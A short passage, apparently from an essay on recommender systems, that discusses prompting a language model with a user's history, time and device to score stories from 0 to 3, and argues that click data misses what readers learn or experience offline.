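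Giving the model information about the reader should help. Ma and colleagues suggest supplying the user's history, the time and the device, and asking for a score from 0 to 3. But a click history is as ambiguous for a language model as for any other predictor, and it leaves out most of what happens away from the screen. If two readers have identical histories but one has already heard about the chemical leak from a neighbour, the model will give the story the same score for both. Unless the user reports it, the model also has no information about whether a recipe worked, or whether someone who stayed up to finish a series was glad of it the next day.
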